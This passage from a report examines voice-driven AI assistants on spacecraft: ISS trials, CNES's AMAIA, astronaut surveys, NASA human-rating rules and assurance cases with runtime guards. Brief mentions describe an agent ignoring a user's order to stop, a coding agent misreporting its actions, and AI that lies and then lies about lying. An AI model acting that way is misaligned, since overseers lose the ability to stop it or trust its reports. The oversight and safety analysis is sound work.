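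Kud-Sverchkov was less positive after he came home. At a press conference on 28 July, two days after landing, he said that the station's AI was still being tested and could not yet help the crew in the way they wanted (Sputnik's Chinese service, 2026, *Russian cosmonaut: the AI system on the space station has not yet truly become the crew's assistant*). He said its developers would have to adapt it to noise, specialist terms and the mixing of languages. Odinokov (2026), in Izvestia's *Cosmonaut Kud-Sverchkov on using AI aboard the ISS*, reports the same three problems. The April article had described all three as dealt with. The July remarks deserve more weight because he had spent eight months with the system and had little reason to play down its success.

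Sergei Krikalev, who runs human spaceflight at the Russian space agency Roscosmos, also described the work that month as an experimental programme that helps the crew write daily reports (Jin, 2026, *AI is already working on the ISS*).

An earlier Russian test helps explain why a system can do well on the ground and then struggle in orbit. In *Analysis of the Software Operation of a Voice Assistant for Cosmonauts*, Rulev, Ashmanov and colleagues (2024) tested a different voice assistant in full-size simulators of three station modules, with the ventilation running, an alarm sounding from time to time and other people talking in the background. Over 27 recordings, the software got 9.8 per cent of the words wrong on average, and 2.6 per cent in the best recording. They considered the software accurate enough for practical use on the station.

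The test combined realistic noise with unrealistic speech. One person, less than half a metre from the microphone, read from a text about space that contained no professional terms. The test therefore left out two of the three things Kud-Sverchkov complained about, jargon and mixed languages. At the average error rate of 9.8 per cent, a transcript of the ten-word scrubber order would contain about one mistake, although real mistakes tend to cluster in the worst recordings.

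This may be tolerable in a system that writes reports, because a cosmonaut can read the draft and correct it before anyone relies on it. The draft therefore serves as a kind of readback. A spoken order to a primary AI would need a similar check, but the crew would often have only seconds to make it.

On 28 November 2026, Roscosmos's deputy head Dmitry Gorshkov announced that cosmonauts would use GigaChat for more tasks. He said the plan includes bringing it into "full-scale operation as an offline AI assistant", according to Sputnik's *Use of AI at International Space Station to Be Expanded* (2026). Kommersant's *Roscosmos announces plans to expand GigaChat's tasks on the ISS* (2026) describes GigaChat's current job as compiling and organising the crew's reports. Neither account names the new tasks or mentions any control over equipment. There seem to be no published figures for how often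 GigaChat mishears a cosmonaut or puts something in a report that nobody said. A year of drafts from orbit is probably enough to calculate both rates, if Sber or Roscosmos kept the recordings and the crew's corrections.

### AMAIA, which is meant to carry out orders

The French space agency, CNES, is developing AMAIA, an assistant with much more authority. *AI4U, Digital Assistant for Operations* (Baron, Marche and colleagues, 2025) proposes using it to control lights, life support, power and robots in a base on the Moon or Mars. So far it has controlled a simulated habitat and a prototype rover. Astronauts can type or speak to it in French or English, and it runs entirely on a local computer.

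AMAIA interprets an order in one of two ways. Every request first goes to a classifier, a small program trained to recognise a list of common requests. For example, it matches "Turn on the light in the greenhouse" to a request to turn on a light, with the greenhouse as the location. If the classifier's confidence is above a set threshold, AMAIA carries out the order in about 0.2 seconds.

Requests that are complicated, or that the classifier is unsure about, go to a language model about the same size as NealAI's. The model chooses a first step, calls a tool and uses the result to choose the next step. One tool reads sensors and switches devices, another drives the rover, and a third searches manuals. A simple order takes about 5 seconds by this route, and a task with several steps takes 8 to 12.

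This second route could suit the scrubber order quite well. The model could read the sensors to find out which scrubber was running, start the standby machine, check that air was flowing and only then shut down the first. Each tool accepts only certain kinds of input, such as a device name, so a vague phrase can't reach the hardware unchanged, but the model may still guess a missing name.

Baron and colleagues do not describe AMAIA reading orders back or asking the crew to confirm them. They say that operators can inspect the model's reasoning and its use of tools, which would help explain a mistake afterwards. In the simulated habitat, a symbol on the screen changes when a device switches on or off, so the crew can notice an error, but only after AMAIA has acted and only if someone is watching.

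The choice between the two routes depends on the classifier's confidence, not on how much harm a mistake could do. In the paper's timing tests, "turn on the light" and "turn off the water pump" are in the same group of simple orders, and either can go through in 0.2 seconds. The pump order needs a much higher confidence threshold, because stopping the pump by mistake could leave equipment without cooling. The designers could fairly easily add a list of devices for which the classifier must always ask first.

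AMAIA can also schedule orders. If an astronaut asks it to turn off the fan in the engineering bay in 20 minutes, a separate program stores the action and triggers it then. The description includes no check for whether the situation has changed before the action is carried out. Even if the order was clear when the astronaut gave it, a colleague may be working in the bay and relying on the fan 20 minutes later. A stored order should therefore include the conditions under which it still makes sense, or AMAIA should announce the action shortly before carrying it out.

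The developers are working on a shared memory that would help with this. If one crew member reported a fault, AMAIA would take the report into account when another later asked about the system. It could also record that somebody has opened a scrubber. But wrong information would persist too, so a misheard remark from one person could affect how AMAIA interprets everyone else's orders.

Six people used AMAIA for a month at the Mars Desert Research Station, where the Belgian and Romanian team had tested Harmony. They could contact their support team only for a limited period each day, such as one hour. They used the typed chat and praised it as clear and quick. The stay also exposed problems with speech recognition, some of which the developers have since fixed. AMAIA is the system that comes closest to taking a crew's orders, but there is no published figure for how often it does what the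 crew meant. Baron and colleagues measured how fast it responds, but left its accuracy, its tolerance of noise and unusual wording, and its task completion rate to later tests.

### Fitting the model on board

NASA's medical assistant, the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant (CMO-DA), advises a crew member who has to treat a colleague without a doctor. It combines language models trained on space medicine with NASA's data on medical risks. *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration Medical Risk* (Le, 2026) describes a simulated mission in which NASA connected the assistant to a hand-held ultrasound scanner so that it could help with a diagnosis during the scan. Le reports that this reduced the need for help from Earth but gives no figures for accuracy.

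Google, which developed CMO-DA with NASA, released some results in August 2025. Three doctors, one of them an astronaut, judged how it handled three invented patients. They rated its diagnosis as 88 per cent likely to be correct for an ankle injury, 80 per cent for ear pain and 74 per cent for pain in the side. Three cases are too few to show how it would do with a real crew. That version also ran in Google's cloud, which a crew near Mars could not use in an emergency. Developers would have to retest any offline version, because a model that fits on the ship's computers may be less accurate.

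Memory is the first limit on model size. Mistral Small, the model behind NealAI, consists of about 24 billion numbers, which take up 48 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. That is too large for the 24-gigabyte graphics card in AMAIA's prototype, but storing each number in half a byte cuts the total to 12 gigabytes, which fits. Knestel and colleagues used a compressed version of Mistral Small and noticed no loss of quality. They contrast it with Kimi K2, which has a trillion numbers. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K2 would need 500 gigabytes, or 21 of those cards.

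AMAIA's card can draw 450 watts. CNES wants to move the system to hardware closer to what a spacecraft could carry, such as Nvidia's Jetson Xavier, a small computer that runs on about 30 watts. The language model would run more slowly there. A model of this type has to read nearly all its numbers from memory to produce each piece of a word, and the Xavier reads memory about seven times more slowly than the card does. If the language model accounts for three of the five seconds that AMAIA now takes over a simple order, the same order would take, very roughly, more than 20 seconds on the Xavier, though a smaller model would be faster. The classifier would still respond almost at once, which would tempt designers to send more orders through it and fewer through the part of the system that can check the sensors first.

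In 2025 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton and Meta announced Space Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that runs on a Hewlett Packard Enterprise computer aboard the space station. It is meant to help astronauts find information in technical documents without a link to Earth, so it answers questions and does not operate anything. Knestel and colleagues write that there are reports of language models on the station but very little published about how they perform.

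Small models have improved quickly, and one that fits on AMAIA's card today is likely to be better than the one NealAI used in 2025. A ship on its way to Mars would miss some of that progress because its computers would be years old by the time it returned. Mission control could send up a better model, but engineers would have to repeat their tests on an identical computer on Earth before the crew gave it any orders, and the crew would have to learn how a new assistant behaves while the mission was underway.

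## Interviews and surveys of astronauts

Few people have talked to an AI in orbit, so researchers have also asked astronauts, and the specialists who train and support them, what they would want from one. Designers can learn from the answers what a crew would refuse to use. The answers are much weaker evidence about safety, because most respondents were describing a system that nobody has built yet.

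### Interviews at the European Astronaut Centre

*Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight* (Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson) reports interviews with 15 people at the European Astronaut Centre in Cologne. Three were active astronauts, with about 900 days in space between them, and the other 12 were engineers, instructors and scientists. Each interview lasted about half an hour and covered what would make a voice assistant useful in space, where existing ones fall short, and whether the needs differ between the space station, the Moon and Mars. Several interviewees had worked with CIMON.

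Interviewees were bluntest about reliability. One engineer said that things in space have to work "ten times out of ten", not six or seven. Another said that everything his team had tried so far had worked very poorly. An instructor would keep an AI in a supporting role, away from spacewalks, until its responses were really reliable. Some of these complaints were about older software that had to learn each user's voice, so current systems may work better than the complaints suggest. "Ten times out of ten" is also a weaker test than it sounds, because a system that fails once in 15 tries on average has about an even chance of working ten times in a row.

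All the published remarks about reliability come from the specialists. The astronauts talked more about control and displays. One wanted to change what appears in the helmet visor without asking mission control, because there might be no connection. Another warned that someone waiting for a spoken reply can lose track of what is happening around them, so speech may be unsafe for complex tasks.

The third imagined asking for a projection of the route during a moonwalk, then telling the assistant to take "it" off because it was in the way. If the visor showed both a map and a route, "it" would be ambiguous. But the astronaut would notice at once if the wrong one disappeared, and could ask for it back. Someone who had imagined giving orders to a life-support system might have set stricter conditions.

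The group insisted that an assistant for the Moon or Mars must work without a link to Earth. Many also disliked the idea of a machine imitating a person. One engineer had asked ChatGPT to play a character and could always tell it was pretending, which he said he would find unnerving. Another objected to a voice that would turn soothing when the assistant detected a raised heart rate. A few people liked some warmth, but most wanted a neutral assistant, especially in an emergency, and designers can easily provide one.

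An instructor who prepares astronauts for spacewalks saw no use for an AI during one at the space station. He said the crew can speak immediately to a controller they know and have trained with, so an AI "would only introduce a risk of miscommunication". This is a strong argument wherever a person can answer right away, although Luca Parmitano and mission control misunderstood each other over that kind of link. The argument is weaker farther from Earth, and another instructor thought that a crew on Mars would probably need such an assistant. The AI may misunderstand them, but even a controller who understood them perfectly could not get a reply to them for 40 minutes.

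Bensch and colleagues are also developing their own assistant, CORE, and conclude that its approach could meet the needs people described. They compare it with CIMON and Alexa and describe it as "designed for transparency and robustness", which is an aim rather than a test result.

### A survey at NASA

For her dissertation, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) sent a survey to 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its analog astronaut office. Between 11 June and 29 July 2025, 27 of them started the survey and 25 finished it. Seventeen of the 27 were analog astronauts, and eight had flown in space.

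Anderson described four situations:

| Situation | What the AI might do |
|---|---|
| Life support | Set the cabin's temperature, pressure and humidity, and ration food and water |
| Routine tasks | Check propellant, trajectory and equipment, and inspect the ship for damage |
| Scrubber fault | Diagnose and repair the main carbon dioxide scrubber while the backup runs |
| Hull puncture | Respond to a micrometeorite strike as air escapes from the cabin |

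For each one, she asked how much the AI should do, how reliable it would have to be, how fully it should explain its decisions and whether people should be able to override it.

When she asked about the AI's role in decisions generally, nobody chose full autonomy. Sixteen people wanted the AI and the crew to collaborate, and 14 wanted people to lead and use the AI as a tool, so at least three must have chosen both. Across the situations, the most popular level was "assistant", defined in the survey as an AI that executes commands under supervision. These respondents were therefore open to a system that acts as well as advises.

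The condition "under supervision" covers both an AI that waits for approval before every command and one that acts while someone occasionally glances at a screen. A crew would have a much better chance of stopping a misread order if the AI waited for approval.

Respondents tended to demand more reliability in more serious situations. In one situation, 92 per cent wanted the AI to be at least 99 per cent error-free. A crew might give about 55,000 orders on a three-year mission, and an AI that only just met that standard could get about 550 of them wrong. The respondents probably didn't mean to accept so many errors, but "at least 99 per cent" includes both an AI that errs once in 100 orders and one that errs once in a million. Designers would have to ask about particular errors, such as turning down the wrong fan or stopping the only working scrubber, to get a usable figure.

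Up to 84 per cent of respondents wanted the AI's decisions to be fully explainable, and nearly all wanted an override available at all times. Most said they would "somewhat trust" an AI when the stakes were high. They would accept only minimal risk of AI failure in life support, navigation and emergencies, but more in scientific experiments. Anderson therefore suggests trying more advanced AI in experiments first, where a mistake would ruin data but not threaten the air supply. However, a crew that had watched the AI run experiments well for a year might then trust it with the air scrubbers, even though success with experiments is little evidence that it can run scrubbers.

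Anderson puts the survey's margin of error at plus or minus 17.6 percentage points. That calculation treats the 25 people as a random sample, but they volunteered, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to do so. The share among everyone invited could have been anywhere from 19 per cent, if the other 98 people had all disagreed with the 92 per cent, to 98 per cent, if they had all agreed. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey can't establish where the true figure falls between them. Anderson also combines the answers of analog astronauts with those of people who had flown in space, so the percentages don't show whether experience in orbit changed anyone's mind.

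The answers also predate the newest models. Those models' greater ability may have made some respondents more willing to delegate, while accounts like Summer Yue's, of an agent that ignored her order to stop, may have had the opposite effect. Even current answers might not predict what respondents would do, since the Army aviators' answers about trust did not predict how much they used the automation.

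### Comments on lies, hidden instructions and blame

Twenty people answered the open question at the end of the survey, though one wrote only good wishes. None of them mentioned a misheard or ambiguous order. The survey's four situations described tasks for the AI rather than conversations with it, so the omission doesn't mean they thought such errors unlikely.

The most relevant comment was about HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The respondent found HAL's malfunction realistic and warned that hidden or conflicting instructions from developers could corrupt everything an AI is connected to. On a spacecraft, such an instruction could make the AI misinterpret a clear order. Suppose developers have told it to save power wherever possible, and a crew member asks for "both scrubbers on". The AI might run them at the lowest setting when she expects full power. To prevent this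 misunderstanding, she would need to read the AI's standing instructions as well as hear it repeat the order.

A false report from an AI can be as dangerous as a misread order. Another respondent wrote that current AI "will confidently tell you lies" and then lie about having lied, and that a human crewmate who did this would lose their seat early in training.

One person cited an IBM maxim that a computer cannot be held accountable and therefore cannot make a decision. The wording in the 1979 training manual, which Anderson quotes in her dedication, is narrower and rules out only a "management decision". The broader version would forbid even the automatic shutdown of the station's cooling pump in 2013, which people accept partly because an engineer can answer for the rule behind it. Responsibility for a misread order is harder to assign because the crew member may have spoken loosely, the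 developers may have trained the model badly, and somebody else may have decided to let it act without asking.

A log would at least help establish what happened. One respondent wanted a readable log that could be brief during an emergency and that kept the reasons an AI recorded while deciding separate from any explanation it wrote afterwards. This distinction matters in cases like that of Jason Lemkin, whose coding agent explained its actions by writing that it had panicked. For a misunderstood order, the most useful entries would be the crew member's exact words, the interpretation the AI chose and the commands it sent.

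Some people put explanations first, but one would be more comfortable with an AI that had outperformed humans in tests, even if it couldn't explain every decision. That makes sense for diagnosing faults, where testers can plant a fault and check the AI's answer. It is less convincing for spoken orders, because only the speaker knows what she meant. She needs to know what the AI took her order to mean, though she may not need to know how it reached that interpretation.

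### Wanting it flexible and predictable

The people interviewed in Cologne wanted an assistant that would never surprise them but would also adapt to them. The instructor who worried about miscommunication suggested that an AI could learn during an astronaut's training which step of a procedure they struggle with. When that step came up in flight, it could show a video of the astronaut doing it correctly. Others wanted the assistant to suit each person's taste, with short instructions for some and regular jokes for others. Bensch and colleagues acknowledge that a more flexible assistant may give more wrong or unexpected answers.

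By contrast, one of Anderson's respondents wanted to "freeze" the AI for the flight, so that it stayed identical to a copy on the ground, where engineers could run checks and simulations.

Suppose the AI has learned that one astronaut says "take it down" to mean switch a machine off, while another means unbolt it from the wall. The AI now interprets each of them more accurately, but an astronaut who overhears the other's order may expect the wrong action. If they swap jobs halfway through a repair, the same words will produce different commands, and a copy of the AI on the ground that has not learned their habits won't reproduce the result.

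Bensch and colleagues distinguish adaptable automation, which changes when the user tells it to, from adaptive automation, which changes itself based on what it infers about the user or the task. They mainly recommend adaptable automation, with a few adaptive suggestions that the astronaut can see and reject. If an AI shortens its answers because an astronaut's pulse has risen, she may not know what has changed, whereas she would know if she had asked for shorter answers herself.

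Even a change the user asks for can remove a safeguard. If a request for short answers also applied to readbacks, the AI might reply "Swapping scrubbers" and leave out which machine it was about to stop. Designers could let the crew choose the tone and length of ordinary conversation but not the contents of readbacks for dangerous commands. They could also freeze the model and keep each astronaut's preferences in a separate list, which the crew could read and engineers could copy to the version on Earth.

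### An override needs someone able to use it

To override an AI, a crew member has to notice the mistake, have time to act and know what to do instead. One respondent, who works for an AI developer, would tolerate more risk of failure if a person could step in before an error did permanent damage or hurt somebody.

Anderson's hull puncture could fall on either side of that line, depending on the size of the hole. In a cabin of 100 cubic metres, a hole one centimetre across would let out at most about 1 per cent of the air each minute. If the AI proposed to close a hatch with a colleague on the wrong side, the crew would have time to object. Through a hole five centimetres across, the cabin could lose about a fifth of its air in the first minute. People might then die while the AI waited for approval, but closing the hatch without it might trap someone. The crew would do better to agree before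 the flight on when the AI may close a hatch without approval, and to give it a reliable way to detect where everyone is.

The crew must also be fit to use the override. Wojdecka, Balint and Platt (2025), in *Future Astronaut-Agent Medical Collaboration Opportunities for Long-Duration Human Spaceflight*, interviewed 25 specialists in fields including space medicine, astronaut training and engineering. They then held workshops in which experts acted out medical problems on a trip to Mars, some as astronauts and one as the AI. In one scenario, an astronaut hides severe sleep loss over medical privacy worries, becomes confused and refuses to engage with the AI. The AI takes on more of the work, calls the ship's medical officer and alerts doctors on Earth.

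A role-play can't show how a real AI or a confused astronaut would behave, but it does reveal a gap in the survey's near-unanimous answer. If anyone can always override the AI, a confused crew member can cancel a correct action. If the AI can judge someone unfit to override it, it could mistake slurred, angry or unusual speech for confusion and ignore a valid correction. Wojdecka and colleagues recommend that crews agree during training on when the AI should involve other people. A second astronaut could then judge whether the first is fit to give orders. That would be harder on the mission they imagined, where only one of the four astronauts lands on Mars and nobody else is close enough to examine that person or reach a switch.

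Crew members also need skill to override the AI. One respondent, who runs 20- to 40-year-old ship systems that have no AI, warned that engineers must stay involved or their knowledge will fade. Another wanted clear ways to work without the AI and asked what would happen if a micrometeorite hit the server and its backups.

All the respondents wanted to help develop and train any AI they would fly with. They could start by recording the orders they give one another during practice repairs, including the vague ones. Test designers have mostly had to invent ambiguous orders. These recordings would provide real examples, and the crewmates who gave the orders could explain what they had meant.

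## Safety rules and the argument for letting such a system act

Recordings of real orders would help engineers test an AI, but someone would still have to decide whether the results were good enough to let it act. For a crewed NASA spacecraft, that person is the agency's Administrator, who grants the human rating that certifies a space system as fit to carry people. A programme needs this rating before its first crewed flight, and the rating covers only certain missions and operating limits. To get it, engineers have to provide assurance, the evidence and reasoning that justify relying on a system for a stated use. A good test score is evidence, but engineers also need a reason to believe the AI will do as well on the mission.

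### What the rules require

NASA's directive on human rating is NPR 8705.2. In May 2026 NASA still listed revision C, although its printed expiry date of 10 July 2025 had passed. The technical requirements are now in a separate standard, NASA-STD-8719.29. NASA moved them there unchanged and intends to revise them to suit its plans for the Moon and Mars (NASA, 2023). Fourteen of them concern software, according to *7.24*, a page of NASA's software handbook.

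A crewed spacecraft must be able to carry out, without help from Earth, any function whose loss would be catastrophic. NASA calls this autonomous operation, but "autonomous" here means only independent of Earth, so the crew can still be in charge. Another NASA handbook page, *HR-39*, requires the ship to be able to make itself safe if the crew is absent or incapacitated.

The crew must also be able to manually override high-level software, including an automatic abort, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. Nearly everyone in Anderson's survey wanted an override too. For steering the ship, NASA does not count choosing among options offered by the automatic guidance as manual control. If the same principle applied to life support, an astronaut who could stop a scrubber only by asking the AI would not have a manual override.

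The July 2026 revision of NASA-STD-3001, NASA's standard on human needs in spaceflight, requires automation to show the crew its current state, its prediction of what will happen next, its health and its configuration (NASA, 2026). This is partly to help people calibrate their trust. Automation must also announce mode changes in safety-critical operations and indicate whether a person or the machine should do a given task. A system that gives advice must warn the crew when it cannot handle a problem.

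A NASA overview of the standard lists the override and the status display among the requirements for human rating, but not the rule about whose task it is. That rule could matter a great deal when four people and an AI share the scrubbers, since each might assume that another was about to start the standby machine.

The European aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance on machine learning in 2024. It covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, but not more advanced automation. A November 2025 proposal for formal rules had the same scope. EASA distinguishes cooperation, in which the AI does agreed tasks towards a person's goal, from collaboration, in which the person and the AI share an understanding of the situation and can change the plan together. An AI that swapped the scrubbers on request would be cooperating, while one that first pointed out an odd voltage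 and suggested another way would be collaborating. EASA also wants systems that take spoken language to acknowledge the user's intent.

ECSS, the European body that writes joint standards for space projects, issued a handbook on machine learning in 2024, but its handbooks contain advice rather than requirements. *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics* (Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues, 2025) points out that ECSS and NASA software standards do not account for AI. In *Space AI*, Wang (2025) calls for common reliability standards for AI in space.

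### Where the rules do not fit

For software that runs critical functions without the crew, NASA's handbook calls for tests that run all of the code. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. This works well for a rule such as "if the loop is too cold and the heater is off, stop the pump", because an engineer can test each condition.

A language model's program contains few decisions of that kind. It mostly multiplies and adds billions of numbers set in training, so a single order may run nearly every line of code, whether or not the answer is right. Developers could reach full coverage quickly and learn almost nothing about how the model interprets "take the scrubber down". The handbook lets them explain why full coverage is impossible or not worth the cost, but they would still need other evidence that the software is safe.

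The handbook also calls for tests of all normal and abnormal scenarios. Engineers could list the 75 or so commands that Clarissa recognised, but they can't list every sentence an astronaut might say or write a test for an anomaly they haven't anticipated.

The ship must also survive at least one inadvertent action by an operator, even after any single system failure. This rule fits the case of a crew member who bumps a switch. When the AI misreads an order, however, the crew member meant to speak and the software may have worked as designed, so the people analysing human error and the people analysing software could each leave the problem to the other. Engineers could avoid this by treating every plausible misreading as an inadvertent action and checking that none could cause a catastrophe by itself.

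Some protections that NASA requires on control panels have no equivalent in speech. Controls for hazardous or irreversible actions need a distinctive colour or other marking, but a spoken order to stop the only working scrubber sounds much like an order to stop a fan, unless the crew has to add an agreed word to dangerous commands. NASA's overview also lists a requirement for command confirmation, but the standard's change log records its deletion in 2023, so it is unclear whether the requirement still applies.

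NASA requires that people be able to recognise 90 per cent of English words in critical communications, and that recorded messages be completely intelligible in realistic noise. But it expressly excludes speech-recognition software from the 90 per cent rule, so the rule sets no minimum for how accurately such software must recognise the crew's speech.

A backup may not help either, because a second system of the same design can fail in the same way in unexpected conditions, according to the human-rating standard. A second copy of the language model would protect the crew if a computer broke, but it would probably misread the same orders.

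### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an AI carries out n orders in a test without misreading any. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any error rate that would make this chance smaller than 5 per cent. The borderline rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 orders without a misreading, they can be 95 per cent confident that the AI misreads fewer than about 1 order in 1,000.

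| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 50 orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 20 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | about 164 years |

Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a million uses as an example of what "rarely" might mean for a well-assured system. Computers can run millions of simulated orders in parallel, but a trial that includes a person listening to the readback takes as long as the conversation.

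With one failure in 3,000 trials, the limit rises to about 1 in 630. Engineers can't fix the fault and continue the count, because the corrected AI is a different system from the one that passed the other 2,999 trials.

The trials also have to be independent. If engineers make 3,000 trials by running the same 30 orders 100 times each, they learn mainly about 30 orders. If no errors occur, they can rule out only an error rate above about 10 per cent (3/30). Similarly, if only 1 in 100 test orders involves a failing machine, 3,000 trials contain just 30 such orders. The engineers could rule out an overall error rate above 1 in 1,000, but from those 30 orders alone they could not rule out a rate of nearly 1 in 10 during a failure, when a mistake would do the most harm.

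There are no relevant trials for an anomaly that nobody has imagined. NASA allows for this kind of uncertainty in its human-rating standard by warning that calculated probabilities depend on assumptions and cannot by themselves show that a system is safe.

### Changing the AI during the mission

Over a three-year mission, developers on Earth will want to correct the AI's mistakes, and may have a much better model to send. NASA's handbook calls for strict control of software versions and a safety review of every change. For conventional software, reviewers can often see which lines changed and work out what else depends on them. But retraining a model can alter millions of numbers, and fixing how it interprets one command may make it misread another.

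Engineers can repeat the old tests on the new version, but a short repeat isn't enough. Suppose an update makes the AI misread 1 order in 500 that it used to get right. A set of 300 test orders would have only about a 45 per cent chance of revealing the error even once. With 3,000 orders, the chance would be almost 100 per cent. Even then, the tests would cover only the AI, and a crew that has learned what to expect from the old version may miss a new kind of mistake.

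A safer way to introduce an update would be to run it alongside the old version for a while. Both would receive the crew's orders, but only the old one could send commands. Engineers could then review every order the two interpreted differently. At 50 orders a day, the two versions would have processed 3,000 orders after two months. The comparison would not reveal orders that both versions misread in the same way, and a crew with an urgent fault might not be able to wait for the update.

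An AI's behavior can also change without retraining. A revised repair manual, a list of an astronaut's preferences, and AMAIA's planned shared memory would all affect how a model interprets the next order. A crew that wanted to keep the AI exactly as tested would have to freeze those too, but then the AI would lack current information about the ship, such as the new location of a scrubber moved last week. A better compromise is to let facts about the ship change, check them separately, and include changing facts in the tests from the start.

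### Putting the trust in simpler guards

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can have very high confidence in the AI itself. They acknowledge that careful training, testing and built-in safeguards can make an AI more reliable, but they want the safety argument to depend on these as little as possible. They would surround the AI with simpler systems they call guards, such as runtime monitors, and show that the guards prevent harm even if the AI makes mistakes. Engineers have used a similar approach for years when they had to put commercial software of uncertain quality into cars.

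NASA's rules do not rule out letting an AI act on spoken orders. The human-rating standard states that it is very difficult to prove complex software free of hazardous behaviour, and it requires the spacecraft to be able to limit the damage such behaviour could cause.

Some guards need AI themselves. A self-driving car's guard, for example, has to recognise pedestrians, which no simple program can do well. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest surrounding such a guard with further guards until the outermost ones are simple enough to analyse fully. Simple guards are easier to build for a spacecraft than for a car because ordinary sensors can measure airflow or the position of a valve. A switch on the scrubber's casing can detect that it is open, so the guard doesn't have to recognise a hand in a camera picture.

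Guards also help when the AI is updated. If the guard stays the same, the evidence that it works still applies. The ship could still become less safe, because a worse AI would send the guard more unsafe commands.

A guard can check that an action is safe, but not that it is what the crew meant. Bloomfield and Rushby note that this kind of protection depends on well-defined requirements, because otherwise nothing can recognise an error when it occurs. "Never let air cleaning fall below this level" is well defined, but "do what the crew member meant" is not, because no sensor aboard can measure what someone meant.

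This difference can injure a crew member. Suppose she wants the laboratory scrubber off so that she can replace a fan, but the AI turns that scrubber up and switches off the other scrubber. The guard doesn't block the change because the cabin still has enough clean air, and she reaches into a machine running at full power. A switch on the casing might protect her hand, but only if an engineer had planned for that danger separately.

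Designers can make part of a crew member's intention checkable by software. Once the AI has named the machine and she has agreed, an ordinary program can store the agreed command and block any that differs from it. This would stop an AI that named one scrubber and then sent the command to the other, but it would not help if she had agreed to the wrong name.

### The safety argument for a robotic arm

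The space company MDA Space and the consultancy Critical Systems Labs are working on an assurance case for an AI that monitors data sent to the ground by a robotic arm used in human spaceflight. An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators already check the data for signs of failure with help from fixed rules, but the rules can't easily handle complicated faults, and busy operators miss subtle ones. The AI adds its findings to the display, and the operators decide what to do.

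*AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* (Casey, Naik and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team is developing the argument and the system together, so that gaps in the argument guide the work. For each claim, the engineers look for reasons to doubt it, which they call defeaters, and try to answer them. For example, the claim that the AI helps operators notice faults might fail if false alarms were so frequent that operators learned to ignore the AI.

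The team argues two main points, that the AI's possible actions are limited and that the operation carries less overall risk with the AI than without it. This comparison is a sensible test, because an AI that spots many faults can still make an operation less safe if people stop looking for faults themselves.

Suppose operators working alone notice 80 of every 100 faults and the AI notices 70. If the operators stay alert, they might notice 24 of the 30 faults the AI misses, for a total of 94. If they become complacent and notice only 5 of those 30, the total falls to 75, which is worse than having no AI. These figures are invented, but they show why the team can't establish its claim by testing the AI alone.

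In September 2025 the team had not finished its answer to the doubts about human behaviour. Gasperski and colleagues' sample argument cites a training manual as evidence, which can show that operators were told to stay alert but not whether they did.

Early tests of the AI gave mixed results. In one kind of test, engineers alter the data in a way that should have a known effect on the AI's answer. For example, shifting normal data by one second should not make the AI report a fault. The team's best models failed 30 of 150 tests for each of five such alterations. In another kind, the engineers tried many combinations of conditions. The models passed 96.6 per cent of these 3,970 tests, but judged only half of the normal cases correctly. This hardly affected the overall score, so the tests must have included very few normal cases. They are therefore weak evidence of how often the AI would raise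 false alarms, which might wear operators down.

Tests of the first kind would suit spoken orders. If an astronaut rephrases the scrubber order without changing its meaning, the AI should send the same commands. If she swaps the names of the two machines, the AI should swap the machines in its commands. Engineers could generate thousands of such pairs automatically. But an AI that misunderstood every version in the same way would pass, so the engineers would still need some orders whose speakers had explained what they meant.

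MDA's system is an adviser on the ground, so the branch of the safety argument about limited actions is fairly easy to defend. For a primary AI, most of the work of defending the argument would go into that branch.

### An assurance case for the scrubber order

An assurance case for the scrubber order could start from a similar comparison. Its main claim would be that, when both scrubbers work, ordering a swap by voice puts a crew member at no greater risk than using the switches. Five smaller claims would support it, each with a defeater.

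| Claim | Evidence for it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI switches off the scrubber the crew member meant | 3,000 orders in astronauts' own words, with readbacks and no wrong machine | A tired crew member may agree to the wrong machine |
| The cabin has enough clean air throughout | Analysis of the runtime monitor and tests on real scrubbers | An airflow sensor may be faulty |
| The AI's records match the real machines | A physical check after every repair | Somebody may swap the cables and skip the check |
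| The crew can notice and undo a mistake in time | Habitat trials with planted errors | The crew may have stopped listening to reports |
| The crew can run the scrubbers without the AI | Regular practice with the manual switches | The crew may skip the practice when it is busy |

The weakest claim in the argument is that the AI switches off the right scrubber. Engineers can check the other claims against physical parts such as a fan, a cable or a switch, but only the crew member knows which scrubber she meant.

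If each order and readback took two minutes, collecting the evidence for that claim from 3,000 of them would take only 100 hours, or five hours each for 20 people. However, 150 orders from one person are not fully independent, and someone in a five-hour test is likely to listen more carefully than someone in the second year of a mission.

The claim might also be false. If the AI misread 1 order in 100 and people missed half of its mistakes in the readbacks, the 3,000 trials would contain about 15 swaps of the wrong machine. That would not settle the main claim, because people also press the wrong switch. To say which method was safer, engineers would have to count those errors too, with the same people and machines.

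The case also does not cover every swap. It assumes that both scrubbers work, so it would not apply if the power converter that feeds them were burning. The AI would need a way to recognise that the conditions for acting no longer held, such as by detecting an unexpected voltage, and should then go back to giving advice. It might fail to notice, so the case also needs a defeater for the conditions themselves, which is that the fault may be one that no sensor can detect.

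### Advice, limited action or full control

A system that only advises needs the least assurance, because a person has to accept its mistaken advice before that advice has any effect. Advice also fits how engineers argue for safety today. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) explains that safety arguments for aircraft rely on automation handing control to a human when there is a problem. The paper is about cockpits with fewer pilots, where the automation would have to handle more of those problems itself.

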